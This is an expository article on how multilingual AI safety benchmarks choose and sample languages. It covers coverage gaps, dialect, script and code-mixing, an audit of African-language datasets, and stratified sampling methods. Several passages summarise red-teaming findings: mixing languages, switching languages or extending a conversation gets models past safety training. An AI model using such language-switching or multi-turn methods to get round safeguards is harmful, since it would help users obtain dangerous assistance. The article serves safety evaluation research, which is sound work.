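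None of the six includes an indigenous language of the Americas, Australia or New Guinea. These regions contain 321 of the 475 genera in the older WALS list, or 68%. Counting macroareas can hide this gap if the count uses the purely geographic version, which puts Java and the Philippines in the same macroarea as New Guinea. A tester could then claim to cover that macroarea with Javanese alone.

A shortage of speakers and translators explains much of the gap in Australia and New Guinea, but less of the gap in the Americas. Quechuan languages differ a good deal from one another, but together they have about 7 million speakers, more than the 5.5 million who speak Finnish, which is in RTP-LX. Translators for such languages are also available. Burkert and colleagues found professional linguists for both Quechua and Guarani when they built M-GATE, a test of grammar and translation.

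### Languages the frame excludes

A language can be excluded before anyone chooses a sample, often because machine translation doesn't cover it. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a safety dataset in 12 European languages. The team translated its starting examples from Polish with DeepL, a commercial service, so it could use only languages that DeepL supports. The team also left out some supported languages, such as Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian, and all 12 languages in the dataset are Indo-European.

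The RefusEU results show how much a safety test can miss when it covers fewer languages. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the English requests but 34.55% of the Latvian ones. The average was 2.02% across the six languages that the paper calls high-resource and 10.25% across all 12. Models wrote the requests separately in each language, so differences between the requests may account for part of the gap. But a team whose translation tool covered only the six high-resource languages would not have seen the problem in Latvian.

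Other languages are left out because they have no single written standard. For M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues required a widely accepted standard variety, an official body that sets its rules, and settled spelling. They also ruled out languages whose written and spoken forms differ too much or whose dialects are too fragmented. Kurdish, with its competing Kurmanji and Sorani standards, did not qualify. The team admits that these criteria favour languages with institutional support and that some of its decisions were politically sensitive.

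Burkert and colleagues needed a standard because their test is about whether sentences are grammatical, which speakers have to agree on. A safety test doesn't need one, because a speaker of Kurmanji or Sorani can tell whether an answer gives harmful help even if no academy has settled the spelling. A tester could therefore include the two as separate entries. Copying the language list of a grammar or translation benchmark would exclude Kurdish for a reason that doesn't apply to safety tests.

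Written tests also exclude all sign languages, and languages that are spoken but not written. Sign languages such as American Sign Language have their own grammar and are not versions of the spoken language around them. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing a model that accepts only text, because deaf signers have to write to it in another language. It would be a gap in a test of a model that accepts video, just as leaving out unwritten languages is a gap in a test of a voice assistant.

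Testers can leave out creoles without deciding to. Haitian Creole has millions of speakers, a written standard and machine translation, so most testers would include it among the languages they choose from. But some typologists leave creoles out of their lists of language families, and a tester who borrows such a list may drop Haitian Creole as a result.

### Dialects, scripts and mixed languages

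Safety tests usually cover only the standard written form of a language. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 harmful or risky prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers, but all of them are in Standard Albanian. The team warns that the dataset may underestimate the risk because people often express harmful ideas in slang or in the regional dialects, Gheg and Tosk. This is plausible, but checking it would require sending models the same requests in dialect.

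Script causes a similar problem. Many people type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, especially on phones, and a good result in the standard script may not carry over. Datasets can also leave out a language's non-Latin script. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found that all of them used the Latin alphabet, so none covered Ajami, the Arabic-based script also used for Hausa.

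Many people also mix languages within a sentence. In one dataset of hostile online speech that Onuoha and colleagues examined, only about 8% of the Kenyan material was purely in Swahili. MultiJail's Swahili prompts are translated into Swahili alone, so they may not resemble what many Kenyans would type. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which mixing languages within a prompt got past GPT-3.5's safety training 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time, though both models are long out of date. Four slices of the African-language datasets include mixing with English, but none of the French slices do.

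Local forms of English are easy to miss because language lists count them as English. Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, has influences from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages but without specific safety training. They sent it 12,500 unsafe prompts based on posts from Singaporean forums, and 50.5% of its answers were toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated English statements about minority groups, 19.5% were toxic. The two tests use different prompts and different automatic judges, so Singlish may account for only part of the gap.

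Lim and colleagues then trained the model on Singlish examples, which lowered the two rates to 8.7% and 5.9%. They claim a 99% reduction in Singlish toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The discrepancy may come from the judges. The trained model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts, so at most 0.4% of its answers can have been toxic without also counting as refusals. The toxicity judge must have flagged many refusals as toxic, perhaps because they repeated offensive words from the prompt. Either way, a fairly small amount of training on local examples made a large difference, and the model refused only 1% of the harmless Singlish prompts.

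### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

Onuoha and colleagues examined what multilingual datasets contain for each language. They divided 21 resources into 25 "language slices", each of which is one language's part of one dataset. Seven slices were in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French, chosen to represent low-, middle- and high-resource languages. For each slice, they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the prompts, who checked them and how many are publicly available to download. They compared the published paper with the online files wherever they could.

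They then sorted the contents into six types of harm. In the table, "native" means text that people wrote in that language or that researchers collected from real use. "Adapted" means a translation that native speakers changed to suit local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
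| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or model-written | Native | Translated |

Neither African language has any native material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm material at all. The team considers this the most worrying gap because people often talk about both subjects through idioms and euphemisms that a translated prompt would probably lack. A model could recognise a direct statement about suicide in Swahili but miss the phrase a Swahili speaker would actually use.

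A shortage of resources doesn't fully explain these gaps. Swahili and French both have native data on four of the six harms, and Hausa has it on two. Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets about a Kenyan election, but French has none. Albanian has far fewer speakers than Hausa or Swahili, yet Zaghouani and colleagues' dataset includes 395 native Albanian prompts on self-harm and 200 on sexual content, which suggests that a small team can fill such gaps if it decides to.

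The audit has its own weaknesses. Only one person judged each slice, and the team found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, so "none" means only that the team found no dataset. The count of 25 slices is also inconsistent, because it includes NaijaOffens, which the team says it dropped. NaijaOffens is a Hausa dataset whose creators announced 17,150 labelled tweets but never released them. Removing it would leave 24 slices but wouldn't change the table, because other native datasets cover the same harms in Hausa.

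### How a language can be listed but barely tested

A benchmark that covers 14 languages may have thousands of checked prompts in one and a few hundred unchecked ones in another. The paper for TukaBench, a 2026 set of harmful prompts in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but Onuoha and colleagues found only 300 online. Another benchmark has just 14 prompts per language. In its best-known result, models refused about 90% of the time in English and 40% in Hausa, but a change in one answer moves a model's refusal rate by about 7 percentage points.

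Translation quality can also differ between languages within the same dataset. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark, used the same process to translate safety policies and conversations into Hausa, Swahili and other African languages, and one native speaker checked 20 examples in each language. The Swahili policies scored 93.30 for translation quality, but the Hausa policies scored 66.37 and were released despite falling below the benchmark's minimum of 70. The Hausa conversations scored 93.31, so the problem was with formal documents rather than Hausa in general.

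Some apparent coverage comes from counting the same text more than once. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on overlapping collections of tweets. Different teams labelled the tweets in different ways, but a model's results on two of these datasets still aren't independent. One of the four has 101,014 items, mostly merged from earlier datasets.

A language may also have a serious test that covers different harms from the ones a reader has in mind. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international exercise on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The exercise had 156 tasks per language, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Someone could fairly report that a national institute had tested AI safety in Swahili, even though the exercise did not cover hate speech, self-harm or any other harm in the audit.

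Onuoha and colleagues want developers who cite a multilingual benchmark to report how large each language's subset is, where it came from and how it was checked. This would take little work, because dataset designers already have most of the information. Only six of the 25 subsets include data on how much their labellers agreed, so readers often can't tell whether people agreed on what counted as harmful.

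### What translated prompts cannot carry

A translated test contains only the harms its writers thought of in the original language. In South Korea, for example, tenants can pay a large deposit instead of monthly rent under a system called *jeonse*, and criminals have developed frauds around it. An English-speaking team that wrote a list of common frauds and had it translated into Korean would be unlikely to include *jeonse* fraud. *XL-SafetyBench* therefore includes harms specific to each country.

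Its second part tests whether models notice cultural problems in otherwise harmless requests. For example, a user asking for help with a larger task might mention in passing that they plan to give chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. The model has to recognise the problem without being asked. Translating the request would preserve its meaning, but in many other countries the gift would not be a problem.

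The Aya Red-teaming set labels harms as "global" or "local". A global harm would be recognisable almost anywhere, while understanding a local one depends on knowing a particular culture or place. The labels let testers calculate separate rates for the two. If a model does well on the global prompts and badly on the local ones, more translations of the global prompts would not reveal the weakness.

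Some local harms involve no hostile user. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave answers in Hausa that presented toxic local products as safe for humans. Translated sets of criminal requests are unlikely to uncover such mistakes, because the user is asking an ordinary question. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, reports that an early version of ChatGPT did worst on requests whose danger was implicit and depended on everyday knowledge. These requests also showed a large gap between English and the other languages. Everyday knowledge varies between places, so translated prompts probably miss some of the most difficult cases.

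The problem also affects languages with more data, such as French. French has about 900 native Aya prompts, but its datasets cover most other types of harm with material translated from English. Several French benchmarks use the same English source prompts, which may partly explain why their results agree.

### Can a model's poor command of a language justify leaving it out?

Some omissions seem reasonable. A model that can barely write a language can't give much harmful help in it, and test results in that language may be misleading. Shah and colleagues argue that when a model has hardly learned a language, tests based on open-ended answers often fail to separate unsafe behaviour from bad grammar. *XL-SafetyBench* reports the same problem among 27 local models. Those that gave fewer harmful answers tended to give more irrelevant or incoherent ones (correlation −0.81), so several looked safe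 mainly because they failed to respond properly.

This is a good argument against treating a low unsafe rate as proof of safety, but a weaker one for leaving languages out, because a model can give a lot of harmful help in a language it handles badly. Hmong and Guarani would have been obvious candidates for exclusion in 2023, because most of GPT-4's answers in them were unclear. Yet it complied with harmful requests far more often in both than in the high-resource languages.

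Models also improve, and Burkert and colleagues found that the gap in translation quality between high- and low-resource languages is narrowing with successive releases. Models may be fluent in 2026 in a language they could hardly use in 2023, so any decision to leave a language out needs a date and a repeat check. In a 2026 study of four African languages by Marx and Dunaiski, cited by Onuoha and colleagues, recent commercial models mostly resisted single translated requests. But the models clearly understood the languages well enough to do harm, because they gave harmful responses in 42% to 71% of longer conversations, depending on the model and language.

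Onuoha and colleagues suggest that the longer conversations still succeed because African languages have so little conversational safety data. But they also report similar success rates in English, which has far more data. The results are therefore better evidence of a general weakness in long conversations than of a shortage of African data. They still show that these languages are supported well enough to be worth testing.

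The excuse that a model can't answer sensibly in a language covers only a few of the omissions. It can't justify leaving out Singlish or Hindi in Latin letters if the model readily answers questions in them, or ignoring self-harm in a language in which researchers have already studied hate speech. Where the excuse might apply, a tester can check it by asking the model ordinary questions in the language and having a speaker count how many answers make sense. If almost none do, the tester can leave the language out and publish that result as the reason.

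## How can a stratified sample for a safety test be drawn?

Suppose a team has the budget to test a chatbot in 20 languages and wants to publish a single unsafe rate. This invented example uses the tiers and speaker counts from the 2023 test of GPT-4 by Yong and colleagues, and formulas that statisticians use to plan household and business surveys.

### State the claim and fix the universe

The team first writes the sentence it hopes to publish: "When people ask plainly for harmful help in their first language, this chatbot gives an unsafe answer X% of the time, averaged over speakers." Averaging over languages would require a different sample.

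A claim about the worst case would too. In the four low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues tested, GPT-4 complied with 35% of requests on average, but 79% of the requests succeeded in at least one language. Someone could reach that higher rate by switching between the languages, whereas the average applies to people who write in their own.

The universe for this claim is the world's roughly 7,000 languages, including many that people hardly ever write.

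### List the frame and what it leaves out

The sampling frame is every language for which the team can hire one person to translate the prompts and another to check them. Suppose the team finds 120 such languages, with 48 in the low tier, 42 in the middle tier and 30 in the high tier.

Lists of languages have the same faults as lists of households. Yansaneh, in *Overview of sample design issues for household surveys*, sets out four of them:

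- **Non-coverage:** Some members of the universe are missing from the list and have no chance of selection. Here the list has 48 of about 6,600 low-resource languages.
- **Duplicates:** Farsi and Persian are the same language, so listing both would double its chance of selection.
- **Clusters:** One entry covers several things. "Quechua" is a group of languages, so the team should list them separately or pick one at random.
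- **Blanks:** An entry has nothing behind it, such as a language that a translation agency advertises but cannot staff.

The team can fix the last three before it draws the sample, but not non-coverage, so it publishes how many languages and speakers are missing. If the 48 low-resource languages have 700 million of their tier's 1.2 billion speakers, the test gives no direct evidence about the other 500 million. For simplicity, the calculations below use each tier's full number of speakers, which assumes that the missing languages resemble those in the frame.

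### Choose the strata

Strata work best when the languages within each one have similar unsafe rates and those rates differ between strata. Resource tier is a reasonable way to group languages because most tests have found higher unsafe rates in languages with less text, although there are exceptions. According to Statistics Canada's handbook *Survey Methods and Practices*, sampling each stratum in proportion to its size is never less precise than drawing from the whole list, and it is much more precise when the strata have different averages. This guarantee doesn't apply when some strata get more than their proportional share of the sample.

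The handbook advises taking at least two units from each stratum, because you can't estimate how much a stratum varies from a single unit. Twenty languages therefore allow at most ten strata. Three tiers fit within that limit, but dividing each tier by six macroareas would make 18 strata. The team uses only the tiers as strata and balances regions and families when it draws the languages.

The team also has to put every language in a tier before the draw. Sources disagree about the tier of some languages, such as Swahili, so the team could otherwise move a language after seeing its unsafe rate and change the tier averages to suit its conclusion.

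### Allocate the places

The low tier contains 94% of the world's languages and 1.2 billion speakers, the middle tier 4.5% and 1.8 billion, and the high tier 1.5% and 4.7 billion. The table shows how different rules divide the 20 places among the tiers.

| Rule | Low | Middle | High | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of languages | 19 | 1 | 0 | How safe is the chatbot in the average language? |
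| By number of speakers | 3 | 5 | 12 | How safe is it for the average speaker? |
| Equally | 7 | 7 | 6 | How do the tiers compare? |
| By square root of languages | 15 | 3 | 2 | The average language, with something on each tier |
| By square root of speakers | 5 | 6 | 9 | The average speaker, with more on the low tier |

Allocating by number of languages leaves out the tier with 61% of speakers. Allocating by speakers leaves only three languages to represent about 6,600.

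The square-root rules are a compromise. In Statistics Canada's example, a rural area has 7,500 of a region's 657,500 people. In a survey of 768 people, the rural area gets 9 interviews under proportional allocation and 55 under the square-root rule. The region's larger city drops from 467 interviews to 398, which barely affects the precision of its estimate, and the smaller city gains a few.

Yansaneh describes another compromise, which the statistician Leslie Kish proposed. It gives each stratum places in proportion to √(*W*² + 1/*H*²), where *W* is the stratum's share of the population and *H* is the number of strata. The second term keeps small strata from getting almost no places. With speaker shares as *W*, the formula also gives 5, 6 and 9 places.

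Square-root allocation is one case of power allocation, which makes each stratum's sample size proportional to the stratum's size raised to a chosen power. Hidiroglou (2025), in *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada*, applies it to strata formed by crossing industry with geography. A larger language test could do the same with tier and macroarea.

### Put more languages where the rates vary more

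None of these rules accounts for how much the unsafe rate varies within a tier. If every high-resource language has a rate near 2%, a few are enough to estimate the tier's average, but if rates in the low tier range from 5% to 50%, the team needs to test more languages in that tier.

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each stratum places in proportion to its weight times its spread:

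$$n_h = n \times \frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k}$$

Here *n* is the total number of places, *W* is the stratum's weight, and *S* is its spread (the standard deviation of the unsafe rate across its languages). For a fixed number of languages, this gives the most precise overall average.

Suppose the spreads are 10, 5 and 2 percentage points in the low, middle and high tiers. Weighting each spread by the tier's speakers gives 1.2 × 10 = 12, 1.8 × 5 = 9 and 4.7 × 2 = 9.4. These add up to 30.4, so the low tier gets 20 × 12 / 30.4 = 7.9 places, the middle tier 5.9 and the high tier 6.2, which round to 8, 6 and 6.

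The team can't know the spreads before the test, so it has to estimate them from a pilot or an earlier study. Such estimates are uncertain, as the 2023 results for GPT-4 show. The rates that Yong and colleagues published have spreads of about 16, 5 and 2.5 points, which would give 10, 4 and 6 places. GPT-4's rates in MultiJail, which used different languages and tier definitions, would give 7, 3 and 10. Each spread comes from only three or four languages, and a current model's spreads could be quite different.

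If the team guesses the spreads wrong, Neyman allocation can be worse than allocating in proportion to the number of speakers. Statisticians therefore often choose an allocation halfway between the two. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* describes this as a good trade-off in many cases. For the 20 languages, it gives the tiers 6, 5 and 9. The table shows the standard error of the overall average, in percentage points, if the team guessed the spreads correctly and if every tier actually has a spread of 5. It includes only the error from testing some languages instead of all of them.

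| Allocation | Spreads are 10, 5 and 2 | Every spread is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| By speakers (3, 5, 12) | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| Neyman (8, 6, 6) | 0.88 | 1.36 |
| Halfway (6, 5, 9) | 0.92 | 1.19 |

The halfway allocation loses little precision if the guess is right and limits the loss if it is wrong. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that precision changes little near the best mix, so the exact mix isn't critical.

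The team in the example has a pilot that supports its estimates. It also wants a usable average for the low tier, so it keeps the split of 8, 6 and 6 languages. The standard error of the low-tier average is then about 3.5 points, compared with 5.8 points if the tier had only three languages.

Statistics Canada also gives a version for strata with different costs, which divides each product by the square root of the cost per unit. If a low-resource language costs four times as much to test as any other, the allocation becomes 5, 7 and 8. This gives the most precise overall average for the budget, but it includes fewer languages from the tier where the chatbot is probably least safe. A team that cares about the low tier itself should first set a minimum number of languages for it.

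### More languages or more prompts?

Testers can spend the same effort on many prompts in a few languages or on fewer prompts in more languages. If they draw *k* languages and use *m* prompts in each, the standard error of the average unsafe rate is about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{S^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km}}$$

Here *S* is the spread between languages and *p* is the unsafe rate. More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose the spread is 10 points and the unsafe rate is near 10%.

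| Languages | Prompts in each | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 315 | 945 | 5.9 points |
| 12 | 79 | 948 | 3.0 points |

Using four times as many languages nearly halved the error with almost no extra prompts. With only three languages, the error would be 5.8 points even with unlimited prompts.

Household surveys have the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, because neighbours tend to be alike. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ. In a language test, *b* is the number of prompts per language, and ρ is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between languages. Here ρ is about 0.1, so 315 prompts per language give a design effect of about 32. The 945 answers from three languages therefore give about as much precision as 29 answers, each from a separately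 drawn language.

Each new language also has a fixed cost, because the team has to recruit translators and reviewers and check that the automatic judge can handle the language. Yansaneh gives a formula for the best number of units per cluster, which here means prompts per language:

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{C_1}{C_2} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

*C*₁ is the cost of adding a language, and *C*₂ is the cost of adding a prompt in a language already included. If a new language costs $4,000 and each prompt costs $10 to translate, check and judge, the best number of prompts per language is 60. Testing 20 languages with 60 prompts each costs $92,000 and gives a standard error of 2.4 points. The same budget would pay for 12 languages with 315 prompts each, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Using 315 prompts per language would be best only if adding a language cost as much as adding about 11,000 prompts.

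These calculations treat the prompts in each language as a separate draw, but most benchmarks translate the same prompts into every language. If the same prompts tend to produce failures in every language, adding languages won't average out an unlucky choice of prompts. In the extreme case, the errors in the table would be 6.0 points with three languages and 4.4 with 12, so 12 would still be better. The problem would be more serious with only 60 prompts. The team can reduce it by using the same 20 prompts in every language and drawing the other 40 separately for each language from a longer list.

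Sixty prompts are also too few to rank the languages. If the true rate in one language is 10%, a test with 60 prompts has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. A team that wants a reliable rate for each language, or for each type of harm within it, needs more prompts.

### Draw the languages

To draw eight of the 48 low-resource languages, the team sorts the list by macroarea and then by family, and takes every sixth language from a random starting point between 1 and 6. Yansaneh calls this implicit stratification. If the starting point is 4, the team tests the 4th, 10th, 16th and so on up to the 46th. Each language has a one-in-six chance of being chosen, and the sample spreads across the sorted list. With a simple random draw, all eight could come from Africa and South Asia.

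The team takes every seventh language in the middle tier and every fifth in the high tier.

| Tier | In the frame | Drawn | Chance of selection | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48 | 8 | 1 in 6 | 16% |
| Middle | 42 | 6 | 1 in 7 | 23% |
| High | 30 | 6 | 1 in 5 | 61% |

This design weights each tier by its number of speakers but, as a simplification, counts every language within a tier equally. A tier's plain mean is therefore an accurate estimate of the average over its speakers only if large and small languages have similar unsafe rates. Suppose half of the low tier's speakers use two large languages with an unsafe rate of 5%, and the rest use the other 46 languages, which have a rate of 20%. The average over speakers is 12.5%, but the plain mean is 19.4%.

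The team could avoid this by making each language's chance of selection proportional to its number of speakers. With 1.2 billion speakers and eight places, each place represents 150 million speakers, so a language with 75 million speakers would have a 50% chance and one with 15 million a 10% chance. The unweighted mean of the selected languages' results would then estimate the average over speakers. Household surveys usually select areas this way, but for languages the method needs reliable speaker counts. It would also make small languages rare in the sample. The team keeps equal chances and says so in its report.

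### Random languages or the most distant ones?

The team could use MaxMin or MaxSum, the rules that pick languages with very different grammar, instead of drawing at random. Random draws suit its claim better because they let the team calculate a margin of error for the average. That margin is approximate here because the team takes every sixth language.

Picking distant languages makes more sense when the aim is to find unusual failures with a small sample. This advantage shrinks as the sample grows. When Ploeger and colleagues drew 20 languages at random from Grambank, the samples contained 94% of the possible feature values on average, compared with 99% for MaxSum. Adding languages beyond 20 made little difference to this coverage. Since the link between grammar and safety is untested, a team looking for failures may do better to choose languages by script, data or earlier test results.

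Grammar can also define the strata. In a 2013 study that Ploeger and colleagues describe, Stoll and Bickel grouped languages into clusters by 12 grammatical features and chose the most typical language from each. A safety tester could use similar clusters but pick languages at random from each, so that the sample would cover different types of grammar and each language's chance of selection would be known.

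A team with both aims can split its budget, for example by drawing 16 languages at random and choosing four because they look risky. It should leave those four out when it estimates the average.

### Replace languages that nobody can test

Even with a careful sampling frame, the only available translator for a language may drop out. If the team then replaces that language with whichever one is easiest to staff, it brings back the convenience sampling it was trying to avoid.

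The team therefore writes a replacement rule before the draw. The team will replace a language only if it can't find two qualified people within six weeks. The substitute will be the next unused language on the same tier's sorted list, usually from the same region and often from the same language family. Nobody may replace a language after seeing any of the chatbot's answers in it.

A language that the chatbot handles badly stays in the sample, and the team reports nonsensical answers separately from refusals.

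Ploeger and colleagues give an example of a replacement rule that causes bias. To avoid near-duplicates, the linguist Östen Dahl removed one language from every pair with very similar grammar, always the one with less data in WALS. This made the sample lean further towards well-documented languages. A rule that always favours the language with more translators would have the same effect.

A fair rule for choosing substitutes reduces the error, but it can't recover the missing results. Suppose nobody can test 12 of the 48 low-resource languages, and the chatbot's unsafe rate is 24% in those and 12% in the other 36. The true average for the 48 is 15%, but a sample with substitutes will give about 12%, however many languages the team draws. The team could use machine-translated prompts to roughly estimate the rates in the missing languages, as long as it reports those estimates separately.

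### Very small strata and compulsory languages

An allocation rule can give a small stratum too few places, or more places than it has languages. Allocating by number of languages, for example, gives the high tier no places. Statistics Canada suggests giving every stratum two places first and allocating the rest by the chosen rule, which changes the allocation from 19, 1 and 0 to 15, 3 and 2. If a rule gives eight places to a stratum with only five languages in the frame, the team tests all five and moves the other three places to other strata. When a stratum has only one testable language, such as a single indigenous language of Australia, the team can merge it with a similar stratum, but it shouldn't then report a separate result for Australia.

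Laws, contracts and markets may also require particular languages, but the others can still be sampled. Survey designers treat a unit that is certain to be in the sample as "self-representing", meaning it counts only for itself. Suppose the company must test five high-resource languages with 2.5 billion speakers between them. Each gets a weight equal to its own share of speakers. The company draws the other 15 languages from the rest of the frame, where the high tier now has 2.2 billion speakers. With the same spreads as before, Neyman allocation gives 7, 5 and 3 places.

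The compulsory languages add no sampling error, because the company tests all of them. But their results don't represent the rest of the high tier. If the company took a plain average of English and three randomly drawn languages, its estimate of the rate in languages such as Polish would depend partly on English, the language it had probably worked hardest on.

### Publish the design with the results

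The 20 languages in the test can produce several different headline figures. Suppose the average unsafe rates are 15% in the low tier, 6% in the middle tier and 2% in the high tier.

| Average | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Over speakers | 5.0% |
| Over the 20 languages tested | 8.4% |
| Over all languages | 14.4% |

The team promised an average over speakers, so its headline figure is 5.0%. With the spreads assumed earlier and 60 prompts per language, the standard error is about 1.1 points, which puts the rate at roughly 3% to 7%. The 8.4% is the easiest to calculate, but it describes neither the average speaker nor the average language, because the team deliberately included extra low-resource languages. The 14.4% depends almost entirely on eight languages and on the assumption that thousands of untested ones resemble them.

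Readers can check the headline only if the team publishes the following:

- the claim, with the date on which the team wrote it
- the full frame of 120 languages, each with its tier, web share, family, script and number of speakers, and the numbers of languages and speakers left out
- the allocation rule, the weights and the source of the estimated spreads
- the sorted lists and random starting points
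- every replacement and the reason for it
- the number of prompts and of unsafe, refused and unclear answers in each language

Onuoha and colleagues also recommend keeping separate records of how the prompts were made and whether native speakers reviewed them. In their audit, native speakers had corrected the text of one translated Hausa dataset, while another dataset that people had written directly in Hausa had no independent review by native speakers.
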